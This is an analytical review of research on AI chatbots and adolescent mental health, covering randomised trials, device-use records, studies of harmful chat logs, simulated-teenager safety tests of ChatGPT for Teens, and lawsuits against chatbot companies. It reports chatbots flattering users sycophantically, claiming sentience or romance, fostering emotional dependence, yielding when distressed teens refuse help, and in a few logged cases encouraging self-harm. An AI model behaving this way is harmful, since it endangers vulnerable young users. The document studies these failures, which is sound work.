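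### What time order leaves unsettled

If students report equal distress in September, but those using chatbots more at the time are more distressed in March, the distress they reported in September can't easily explain the difference. But distress may start before a questionnaire detects it. A girl who is becoming depressed may first sleep badly and avoid her friends, then start talking to a chatbot, and only later report feeling worthless. Her chatbot use would come before her high distress score, even though her depression began before both.

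A random-intercept model removes the influence of anything that stays the same during the study, such as a student's temperament or a long-standing disability, but not of things that change, such as bullying that starts between two waves.

Long gaps between surveys can also hide short-lived effects. If a bad conversation with a chatbot lowers a teenager's mood for two days, researchers who return after six months will probably miss it. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research agenda, recommends measuring use and risk often enough to catch such changes, for instance with short questionnaires during the day. This would show more precisely what came first, but not whether one caused the other. A quarrel at lunch, for example, could lead a student to use a chatbot that afternoon and also make her miserable that evening. Researchers can rule out such shared causes only by randomly assigning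 who uses the chatbot.

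## Experiments: what happens when people are assigned to use a chatbot

Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 students, 300 of whom have been bullied, and a computer picks 500 at random to use a chatbot. Each group will have about 150 of the bullied students, and will rarely have fewer than 135 or more than 165. Unmeasured confounders will be split in much the same way. Distress can't have led these students to the chatbot either, because the computer picked them at random. Any remaining imbalance is due to chance, and the confidence interval allows for it.

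Random assignment protects against confounders only when researchers compare the groups as they were assigned. If they instead compare people who used the chatbot a lot with people who used it little, confounders can affect the result, because participants chose how much to use it. Confounders can also affect the result if many people drop out. The result applies only to the chatbot in the trial, the kind of people who took part, how long they used it and what the other group did instead.

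### A month of talking to ChatGPT

The best-known trial of a general-purpose chatbot comes from MIT and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to receive a personal topic each day (such as what they were most grateful for), receive an impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped technology), or talk about whatever they liked. They also randomly assigned people to type or to use one of two voices. They analysed data from 981 people, whose average age was 40.

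People assigned personal topics ended the month lonelier than people who chose their own topics (by 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4) and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (by 0.06 on a scale from 1 to 5). Both differences are tiny, and neither can be attributed to random assignment alone, because the researchers adjusted for how many minutes people spent chatting. The assigned topic itself affected those minutes, which averaged 5.1 a day with personal topics and 6.0 with free choice. For example, if many people in the free-choice group chatted for ten minutes a day because they enjoyed it, but only people having a hard month did so in the personal group, comparing the ten-minute users would mean comparing contented people with troubled ones.

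The trial is better known for finding that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more dependent on it, even compared with people who had started at the same levels. But nobody assigned them to chat for longer, so although the trial was randomised, this finding has the same weakness as the longitudinal studies.

The trial also can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it, because every group used it. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the groups, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Many people left or didn't follow the instructions, and the researchers analysed only 39% of the 2,539 who enrolled.

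### Does talking to a chatbot change whom people turn to?

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used the same trial to study whom people would choose to talk to about personal issues. Among participants assigned personal topics, the share who would choose AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% over the month, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. (People could choose both.) Among those assigned impersonal topics, neither share changed by more than two percentage points. This comparison did not adjust for minutes of use, so it is closer to a true randomised effect, although the heavy drop-out affects it too.

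The researchers also ran two shorter experiments, with 944 people in the analysis. Participants first said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Those who had wanted the AI and got it rated the conversation better than people who talked to a human. Those who had wanted a human but got the AI mostly did not, although a language model graded the AI's replies as about equally empathetic in both cases. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which most young users call chatbots helpful, because those users chose to ask a chatbot.

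Afterwards, 70.1% of the people who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Psychologists worry that AI will displace human support, and it could begin this way. But participants were only saying what they would do, and the human they could talk to was a stranger. Someone who prefers talking to a chatbot over a stranger may still prefer talking to a friend or relative.

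### Warm chatbots and emotional conversations

The largest trial tested both the chatbot's warmth and the topic of conversation. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of an AI model to make five versions. The warmest joked, described feelings and showed an interest in the user's life, while the coldest was formal and distant. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version and to one topic, either their emotions and personal lives or British politics. Participants were asked to chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about 89% completed the trial.

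Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and well-being. The difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. But people who used warm versions felt sadder when the conversations ended (by 6 points out of 100) and were more interested in seeking AI companionship in future (by about 6 points). Warm versions also improved people's mood straight after a conversation, though this benefit shrank over the month.

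The topic of conversation did affect emotional health. People who talked about their emotions ended the month 0.06 standard deviations worse off than people who talked about politics (confidence interval −0.11 to −0.01). They also relied on the chatbot more, by almost 9 points out of 100.

Kirk and colleagues suspect that this difference arose because people who discussed their emotions missed a benefit, not because the conversations directly harmed them. They base this on a separate trial, in which 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered the same questions a month later. Compared with them, people who had discussed politics for a month were somewhat better off, and people who had discussed their emotions were about the same. However, people were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between topics.

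### Chatbots compared with people and pastimes

A trial at the University of British Columbia is more relevant to young people. Its 296 participants were in their first semester at university, when many students have just left their friends behind. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting another first-year student they did not know, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports that the lead researcher registered the plan in advance.

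Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students reported less negative mood after talking to the chatbot, Sam, than after writing in the journal, but this did not make them less lonely two weeks later.

The conclusion depends heavily on the comparison group. The researchers would have concluded that Sam made no difference to loneliness if they had compared it only with the journal, and Sam would have looked like a poor choice if they had compared it only with the other student. The journal is probably the fairer comparison for a student with nobody to text at midnight.

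Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return support when texting a person. Li suggests that people feel they matter when they can give support as well as receive it. If so, chatbots may do little to strengthen the weak sense of mattering that the Ontario researchers found among students who confided in chatbots. The trial did not test this explanation directly.

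Companion chatbots have had similar results in adults. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. It found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships, though a trial of this size could easily miss a small effect. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more, but the study did not randomly assign how humanlike it seemed.

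### Chatbots built to support mental health

Very little of the evidence on purpose-built chatbots comes from adolescents. In *Generative AI in Youth Mental Health Apps*, Høgsdal, Kyrrestad and Kaiser (2026) looked for studies of apps that use generative AI (programs that compose their own replies) with people aged 11 to 24. Their November 2025 search found 517 articles, of which five met their criteria. Only two of the five were randomised trials, and the average age of participants in both was about 20.

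The one study of mainly school-age children followed 116 students aged 10 to 18 who used an app called Alongside. Their anxiety and depression did not change significantly after one or three months. Their general distress was slightly lower after one month but not after three, and their hopelessness was moderately lower after three. The study had no comparison group, so these changes might have happened without the app.

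In the larger randomised trial, 657 young adults in China either used a companion chatbot inside the video app Douyin or waited for access. The chatbot slightly reduced depression, but the group a person was in accounted for only about 1.6% of the variation in scores after two weeks and 0.5% after four. The chatbot also had a small effect on anxiety after four weeks. People on a waiting list know they are not getting the treatment, which can make it look better than it is. In the other trial, 75 students used a to-do app with or without a chatbot. The chatbot reduced procrastination but not stress, and 39% of those who talked to it reported illogical replies.

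None of the five studies measured harm systematically, so it is only weakly reassuring that they reported no harm to mental health. Even if the researchers had checked all 116 Alongside users carefully and found no serious harm, the true rate could still have been as high as about one in 40.

In an early trial, college students used Woebot for two weeks, and their depression fell about 0.44 standard deviations more than that of students who received only information, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial at several institutions, students using an app called Flourish reported more positive emotions than the comparison group by the end (0.33 standard deviations).

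Reviews that combine many trials have found similar results. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* covers chatbots that teach people to question unhelpful thoughts and change their behavior. The chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations in ten studies, but had almost no effect on anxiety (0.03) in eight. At least four of the seven questions in the Ontario questionnaire were probably about anxiety, so a chatbot with these effects might barely change a student's score.

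*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of trials with adolescents and young adults, found the most reliable benefits for chatbots that select replies from a prepared collection. Results varied more for generative chatbots, which compose their replies, as ChatGPT does. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 14 randomised trials of generative chatbots and found small to moderate improvements, but Høgsdal and colleagues describe the participants as adults.

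### Who starts, who stays and who is left out

Some studies without a comparison group report quick improvements. In *Generative AI–Powered Mental Wellness Chatbot for College Student Mental Wellness* (Reyes-Portillo, So and colleagues, 2025), 50 college students with raised anxiety or depression used a chatbot called Wayhaven. Their anxiety fell by about two points on a 21-point scale within a week. But people who join a study because they feel unusually bad tend to feel better a week later even without treatment.

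Keeping students in a study is also difficult. *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot* (Pinna, Galletta and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at a Swiss university whose counsellors offered an app to 100 students. Of these, 47 accepted, 20 used the chatbot enough for the researchers to analyse, and only six completed the final survey. If students who found the app useless were less likely to reply, the six responses would make it look more helpful than it was. Outside studies, people use such apps even less, as *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) notes.

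The Swiss counsellors did not offer the app to students they considered at high risk, and the researchers excluded anyone who reported thoughts of self-harm or very severe depression. This was sensible, but it means the study provides no evidence about the students for whom a bad reply could be most dangerous. Both this team and the Wayhaven team included people affiliated with the company behind its app.

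### Which chatbots appeal to young people

Two experiments tested how young people react to the way a chatbot presents itself, without having them use one. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) recruited 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. They all read two conversations about classmates ignoring a student's ideas for a group project. In one, a *relational* chatbot spoke like a caring friend and promised "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the other, a *transparent* chatbot was supportive but said that AI has no feelings and gave advice in a more neutral tone.

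Among adolescents who stated a preference or liked both equally, 66.8% preferred the relational chatbot and 13.8% preferred the transparent one. Parents choosing for their children also favored the relational chatbot, but by a smaller margin (53.4% to 28.8%). Adolescents felt emotionally closer to the relational chatbot (3.62 against 2.83 out of 5) and trusted it somewhat more. They also rated it slightly more helpful, but that difference was not statistically significant.

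Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot were more anxious than those who preferred the transparent one, by about 0.6 standard deviations. They were also more stressed, and their parents reported poorer family relationships. These differences are correlational, since anxiety and family relationships weren't randomly assigned, and only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent chatbot. Still, the result fits the idea that distress leads young people to chatbots and suggests that it may also affect which kind they choose. In the British trial, warmth increased adults' attachment without improving their emotional health. If adolescents respond in the same way, the more anxious ones may prefer chatbots that are harder to give up.

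In the other experiment, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, asked 768 college students to imagine that their university had introduced a chatbot. The description they read included a promise to protect their information, a warning that the chatbot could not replace professional care, both, or neither. The warning alone lowered students' rating of how likely they were to rely too much on the chatbot from 3.10 to 2.66 out of 5, and raised their intention to seek professional help when they needed it, from 3.34 to 3.77.

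With both messages, the results were better still (2.42 and 3.96), but students were also more willing to use the chatbot, which could be a problem if the privacy promise isn't true. The students answered right after reading that the chatbot was no substitute for a professional, so they may partly have been repeating that message. Someone who sees the same warning every night for three months may also stop noticing it.

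### Why trials and surveys seem to disagree

Many trials find that chatbots help, but surveys find that young people who confide in them are worse off. This is partly because the trials and surveys concern different products. Chatbots built to treat symptoms produce the clearest improvements, but trials of ChatGPT and similar programs have found little lasting effect on mental health in either direction.

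But both results could be true of the same chatbot. In Ontario, 57.7% of the chatbot users were above the clinical threshold for emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of other students. If emotional problems follow a bell curve, that gap is about 0.74 standard deviations. Suppose that chatbots had improved their users' symptoms by 0.40 standard deviations, as much as the therapy chatbots reduced depression. About 72% of those users would then have been above the threshold without chatbots. The improvement would have lowered that to the observed 57.7%, still nearly twice the rate among other students.

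If chatbots had instead worsened symptoms by 0.06 standard deviations, the difference between emotional and political conversations in the British trial, about 55% of the users would have been above the threshold without chatbots. Harm of that size would explain only a small part of the Ontario gap and about a fifth of the 0.30 standard deviations that remained after adjustment.

If the effects in Ontario were about as large as those in the trials, most of the gap must come from distress that led students to chatbots or from confounders. The trials are fairly good evidence that a few weeks of ordinary conversations don't cause most of the gap. They are much weaker evidence about a 13-year-old who has confided in a chatbot every night for two years. Participants in the largest trials were adults who talked for only minutes a day and followed instructions, and many had no personal reason to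 seek out such conversations.

### A trial that would test the Ontario question

The most direct experiment would randomly assign young people to start confiding in a chatbot. In a similar experiment, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), researchers asked one group to use AI for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day and another to use it as usual. Asking distressed teenagers to use AI this way would be hard to justify.

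A more ethical trial would recruit teenagers who already confide in a general-purpose chatbot and ask a randomly chosen half to stop confiding in it for eight weeks, though they could still use it for schoolwork. The others would carry on as before, so the trial would not introduce anyone to a new risk. Both groups would have the same access to a counsellor, because offering one only to the group that stopped would mix the effect of counselling with the effect of stopping. Both groups would then have more support than most teenagers do, which might make any effect of the chatbot smaller.

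Researchers would ask about symptoms at the start, every two weeks during the trial and a few months after it ends. They could use the seven Ontario questions, but these would have to cover the past two weeks instead of six months. They would also measure loneliness, mattering and how often the teenagers talked to friends and parents about their problems. Unlike in the studies in the rapid review, researchers would ask every participant directly about harm, including self-harm and frightening or harmful replies.

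Some teenagers asked to stop would not manage it, and they might well be the most distressed. Leaving them out would make stopping look better than it is, so the main analysis would have to count everyone in the group they were assigned to. This makes the comparison fairer but shrinks the measured difference. Suppose confiding in a chatbot accounts for the whole adjusted Ontario gap of 0.30 standard deviations, and stopping for eight weeks would undo it. If only half of the group stopped, the expected difference would be 0.15. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the trial would need about 700 teenagers in each group, plus extra to allow for dropout. Detecting an effect of 0.06 with the same probability would take more than 4,000 in each group, even if everyone followed the instructions.

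The trial would have to exclude teenagers with current suicidal thoughts and get them immediate care, and an independent committee would need the power to stop it. Getting parents' consent would be harder. Most of the young Americans in RAND's second survey who asked chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody, so asking parents to let their daughter join a study of teenagers who confide in chatbots would reveal that she does. Researchers could instead ask parents for permission to study AI use in general, explain that some students might have to change how they use it, and keep each student's answers private unless she was in danger.

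If resources allowed, another group could switch to a purpose-built mental health chatbot. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) used a comparable design, assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. In a study of teenagers, such a group would help show whether any harm came from confiding in a chatbot at all or from confiding in one not designed for mental health support.

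If the teenagers who stopped became less distressed than those who carried on, this would be strong evidence that chatbot use had been making them feel worse. If they became more distressed, the chatbot had probably been helping. A difference close to zero, with a narrow confidence interval, would suggest that the Ontario link comes mainly from reverse causation or confounders. But stopping for eight weeks might not undo harm that had built up over years. For example, if a boy's friends drifted away while he was talking to ChatGPT, they won't necessarily come back when he stops.

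## Records of use, tests of chatbot answers, and reported harms

Few teenagers could accurately say how many minutes they spent with a chatbot last month or repeat what it told them. Researchers can partly measure that time from device records, and they can read what the chatbot said in saved conversations.

### What children's devices recorded

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 6,488 American children aged 4 to 17 whose parents had installed Aura, a paid monitoring app. Between September 2024 and April 2025, Aura recorded when the children typed into AI apps. It also used network traffic to detect ChatGPT.

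Nearly a third of the children (31.9%) used an AI app. The share rose from 9.4% at ages 8 and 9 to 50.4% at ages 15 to 17. Most of these users (78.8%) had used ChatGPT. Seven of the 17 most common apps were marketed as companions, but only 8.3% of users had used PolyBuzz, the most popular of the seven.

The median user spent about 11 seconds (0.18 minutes) a day on AI apps. The mean was 2.37 minutes because a few children used the apps very heavily, with the heaviest user averaging 172.5 minutes a day. Three quarters of users averaged less than one minute a day, so the mean is a poor guide to typical use. The remaining quarter accounted for at least 87% of the total time.

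The researchers describe a small group who spent more than 30 or 40 minutes a day on AI apps, but they estimated this from the mean and standard deviation and did not report how many children the group included. Users averaged 2.37 minutes a day, so at most 8% of them could have averaged 30 minutes or more. That is at most 2.5% of all the children in the study.

The unadjusted excess in the Ontario result was about 2,400 students, or 6% of those surveyed. If Ontario students used chatbots about as much as these American children, harm to those who typed for half an hour a day could explain less than half of that excess, even if chatbots had pushed every one of them over the clinical threshold.

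Daily averages also don't show how children spread their use over time. Aura had about 141 days of data per child, so the median user spent roughly 25 minutes on AI apps in total. This could be a boy who checked a homework answer every week, or a girl who wrote to ChatGPT only once, when she was very upset. The Ontario survey would probably have counted only the girl as having affective use. Maheux and colleagues could not tell these children apart, because they measured time and not what the children typed. About 39% of users had opened an AI app between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m., but some of them may have been doing schoolwork. The researchers also had no information about the children's mental health, so they could not test whether heavy users were more distressed.

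The records also miss chatbot use in a web browser, spoken conversations and, because the measure depends mainly on typing, much of the time spent reading replies. Children who know that their parents monitor their phones may confide in a chatbot on another device. Five of the eight researchers worked for Aura. The data are more than a year and a half old, and heavy use may be more common today, given the growth in use that RAND found during 2025.

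### Conversations of people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the conversations of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The 391,562 messages were too many to label by hand, so the Stanford-led team used an AI model to mark each one for features such as flattery or a claim to have feelings. They compared a sample of 560 labels with their own, and the model's labels matched the human majority 77.9% of the time.

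More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in the conversation may have been more likely to become romantic.

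The researchers checked every message that the model had marked as suicidal and confirmed 69. The chatbots acknowledged the person's feelings in 66.2% of these cases, and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9%, or about seven cases, they encouraged or facilitated self-harm.

These percentages don't show how often chatbots harm people. *AI chatbots often encourage delusions and self-harm, study finds* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that the participants took part because something had gone wrong, and that a support group called the Human Line Project referred 12 of the 19. The researchers also excluded conversations without signs of delusion. The same conversations could have come from 19 people among 20,000 users, which would be alarming, or among 200 million, which would be extremely rare.

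Without a comparison group, the study also can't show how much sycophancy contributed. If chatbots flatter people who come to no harm just as often, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people were harmed, though it could still be dangerous for people who are already vulnerable. The conversations do show how harm may unfold, because they record what the user wrote, what the chatbot replied and what the user wrote next. The seven or so replies that encouraged self-harm show that safeguards could fail in real use, however rarely.

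None of the 19 is known to have been a teenager. Only four gave their age, and they were between 30 and 55. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) covers 185 reports that the Human Line Project received between August 2025 and February 2026, about half of them from relatives, partners or friends. Thirteen reports concerned people under 18. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, and that the chatbot had supported the person's beliefs in about half of those. Four reports described a death by suicide.

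Nobody verified these accounts. Relatives and friends mentioned isolation 54 percentage points more often than people describing their own experience. The form for relatives and friends asked about isolation directly, and people may also notice it more easily in someone else. Morrin and colleagues present the reports as an early warning and say the reports don't show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it.

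### How a conversation could worsen distress or ease it

A chatbot's sycophancy can harm users who have no delusions. Suppose a boy who dreads school asks a chatbot whether he should stay at home tomorrow, and it agrees that he deserves a rest. He feels better right away, so he asks again the following week. Each day he misses makes going back more frightening. He would probably still tell a survey that the chatbot was helpful, because each conversation eased his anxiety that evening. Reassurance can work in much the same way. The Texan student who kept asking ChatGPT whether his grades would be all right may have felt calmer after each answer, but only until he began to doubt again.

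Long conversations can make this worse. Each reply depends on the whole conversation, along with instructions from the company that runs the chatbot. After 200 messages, much of that text may be the boy's bleak account of his life and the chatbot's sympathetic replies, which makes another reply in the same spirit more likely. Warning signs may also be far apart. He might mention early on that he has quit football, and much later that his family would be better off without him. A chatbot that responds only to the latest message could miss the connection.

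*DelusionEval* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop in which chatbots amplify early signs of vulnerability. Its test, built from the conversations of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, found that chatbots available in August 2026 still showed behaviour typical of such spirals. There is some evidence that real harm followed an increase in sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and Morrin and colleagues found that most of the harms with known dates in their reports began between April and September that year. But chatbot use was also growing quickly at the time, which could have produced the same pattern.

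A chatbot could also help the boy who dreads school. It could explain that avoiding something frightening usually makes the fear stronger, suggest going in for just the first two lessons, and help him write to a teacher he trusts. It could do this at 11 p.m., when he might otherwise lie awake. If he wrote that he did not want to be alive, it could ask whether he was safe, give him a crisis line number and help him decide which adult to tell. The benefit of a good referral might come entirely from the person he spoke to next.

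Trials of therapy chatbots suggest that this kind of help is realistic, but records of real conversations in which a general-purpose chatbot helped a teenager are harder to find. Support groups collect reports from people who were harmed, but a teenager who felt better after a conversation and then talked to a parent has little reason to send it to anyone.

### Tests with simulated teenagers

Researchers can test how chatbots respond to distressed teenagers by writing the teenagers' messages themselves, which avoids putting any teenager at risk. In 2025, CBS News reported on research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which showed how a savvy teenager could get around ChatGPT's safeguards. That November, Common Sense Media (2025) and a Stanford laboratory reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had become better at handling explicit mentions of suicide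 but often failed to recognise other mental health conditions. The full report, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), described replies that were good in short exchanges but became much worse as conversations grew longer.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) is the newest large test and covers 2026 models. It tested 18 chatbots from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, on subjects such as self-harm, abuse, medication and attachment to the chatbot. An AI model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges, and another graded the chatbot's replies against 22 safety criteria.

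The researchers ran each scenario in several versions, such as one in which the teenager agrees to talk to a parent and another in which she refuses. They ran every version with and without an instruction telling the chatbot that the user was a teenager, that safety came first and that it should not encourage emotional dependence. This produced 32,555 conversations in total.

| What the chatbot had to do | Failure rate without the instruction | Failure rate with the instruction |
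|---|---|---|
| All 22 criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Avoid encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Keep romantic and sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Avoid helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Respond to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Respond to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

The instruction worked best for things it specifically told chatbots not to do. It did not make them better at noticing when a teenager only hinted at suicide. Even on emotional dependence, the improvement was mostly from failing to partly passing. The published figures imply that full passes rose only from about 4% to 18%.

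The overall failure rates overstate how often a chatbot would fail in a single conversation, because a chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any of about nine versions of that scenario. If a chatbot had an independent 6% chance of failing in each of nine versions, it would fail at least once 43% of the time. The real versions share much of their text, so the true rate per conversation must be higher than 6%. When the researchers compared teenagers who accepted outside help with those who declined it, they counted each version separately, and the failure rates without the instruction were 19.9% and 23.7%, respectively. These are probably closer to the rate for a single conversation, although they cover only conversations in which the chatbot had offered help.

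Overall failure rates also differed greatly between chatbots. Without the instruction, they ranged from 14.0% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. With it, they ranged from 7.5% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. A general statement about how AI chatbots treat distressed teenagers may therefore be quite wrong for some products.

The chatbots' failure rates also depended on how the teenager behaved. Without the instruction, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points when she declined outside help, and failures on diagnosing mental illness rose by 11.8 points when she kept pressing after the chatbot had set a limit. Many real teenagers may behave like this, since most users in RAND's second survey had told nobody about their use. A chatbot that gives in when a teenager refuses to involve anyone else performs worst for those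 who have little other help.

Some chatbots write out their reasoning before they reply, and this reasoning helps explain these failures. When the reasoning did not identify a risk, 66% of replies failed. When it identified the risk but did not include a plan for everything the criterion required, 58% failed. When it identified the risk and included a plan for every required step, 14% failed. Chatbots that deliberately skipped a step almost always did so because the teenager had already refused help. These results fit research reported in TIME (Nix, 2026, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*), which found that chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer people to help.

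SAFE-Teen used simulated teenagers. Clinicians found them mostly or very realistic, but adolescents did not check them. The AI grader's agreement with clinicians on whether replies passed was moderate (0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement), based on only 58 ratings. The researchers reached the chatbots through connections meant for software developers, so they did not test every safeguard in the companies' own apps. Clinicians wrote the scenarios to cover situations in which a bad reply could do harm, so the 43.3% failure rate is not an estimate of how often teenagers' ordinary conversations go wrong. For much the same reason, the 19 people in the Stanford study can't be used to estimate how common harm is.

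### Testing ChatGPT for Teens

In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls, which can notify parents in some high-risk situations. In January 2026 it said it would estimate users' ages and automatically apply protections to those who seemed to be under 18. On 18 August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter settings for users aged 13 to 17. Under OpenAI's rules, the chatbot should not claim to have feelings for these users or encourage emotional dependence.

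Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT with teenage accounts that summer and repeated the same prompts after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated on 7 October 2026, covers more than 4,000 prompts. The testers posed as teenagers with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, mania and eating disorders, according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026).

After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers considered necessary. The testers also set a threshold of 95% for five severe harms, and ChatGPT fell short on three of them. Common Sense Media justifies this threshold by pointing out that a single miss can be fatal.

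*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports that when a reply should have included a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline 33% of the time before the launch and 23% afterwards. Referrals to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. But ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult, and it refused sexual roleplay. The testers told NPR that its answers in a crisis had generally become shorter and better in substance.

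The fall in hotline referrals from 33% to 23% could be chance if reviewers flagged only 100 prompts, but almost certainly is not if they flagged 1,000. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model over the summer, so the new teen settings did not necessarily cause the decline. Even at the higher rate, two thirds of the replies that needed a crisis resource did not name a hotline.

ChatGPT also continued to respond as if it were the user's friend. When a tester wrote that her other friends thought she talked to it too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me." A teenager who was already withdrawing from her friends could easily take this as permission to keep doing so.

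The testers and OpenAI disagree about why some alerts to parents didn't arrive. Testers received none on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, even after up to an hour of conversation about subjects such as self-harm. They received four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. OpenAI told NPR that a new link takes several hours to start working and that the testers hadn't waited long enough. The testers replied that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts. If OpenAI is right about the newest accounts, the missing alerts there are weak evidence of how the system works for a family that linked its accounts months ago. The delay doesn't explain the missing alerts on the accounts that had been linked for longer.

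None of these protections helps a teenager whom ChatGPT treats as an adult. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults, mentioning things like puberty and middle-school homework. Eventually they said repeatedly that they were 13. Fowler reports that ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched the accounts to the teen settings. A real 13-year-old who gave a false birth date might go without these protections for at least a week.

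Common Sense Media campaigns for children's online safety and wants ChatGPT restricted to adults until OpenAI fixes these problems. Its testing institute is partly funded by the technology industry, including companies whose products it tests. Neither fact makes the results wrong, but independent researchers should repeat the tests, especially the disputed ones on alerts.

### Lawsuits and the companies' replies

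The claims in the lawsuits are much stronger than those from the tests. A complaint contains one side's allegations, which are not findings until a court has examined the evidence.

Many early cases concern the deaths of teenagers. A Florida mother sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleges that the chatbot drew him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his death, according to CBS News. In November 2025, lawyers filed seven suits against OpenAI on behalf of teenagers and adults, some alleging wrongful death. The lawyers claimed that the company had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025).

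States also sued chatbot companies in 2026. In January, Kentucky sued Character.AI, alleging that it had preyed on children and led them to self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes this as the first case of its kind by a state. In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI.

On 14 October 2026 eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but used the same lawyers and many identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and promoted, assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They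 also argue that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to make users dependent, and collected children's data without proper consent. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*).

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company cited its parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate settings, acknowledged no system can be perfect, and said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Moore and colleagues note that Character.AI has announced that it will end open-ended roleplay chats for users under 18.

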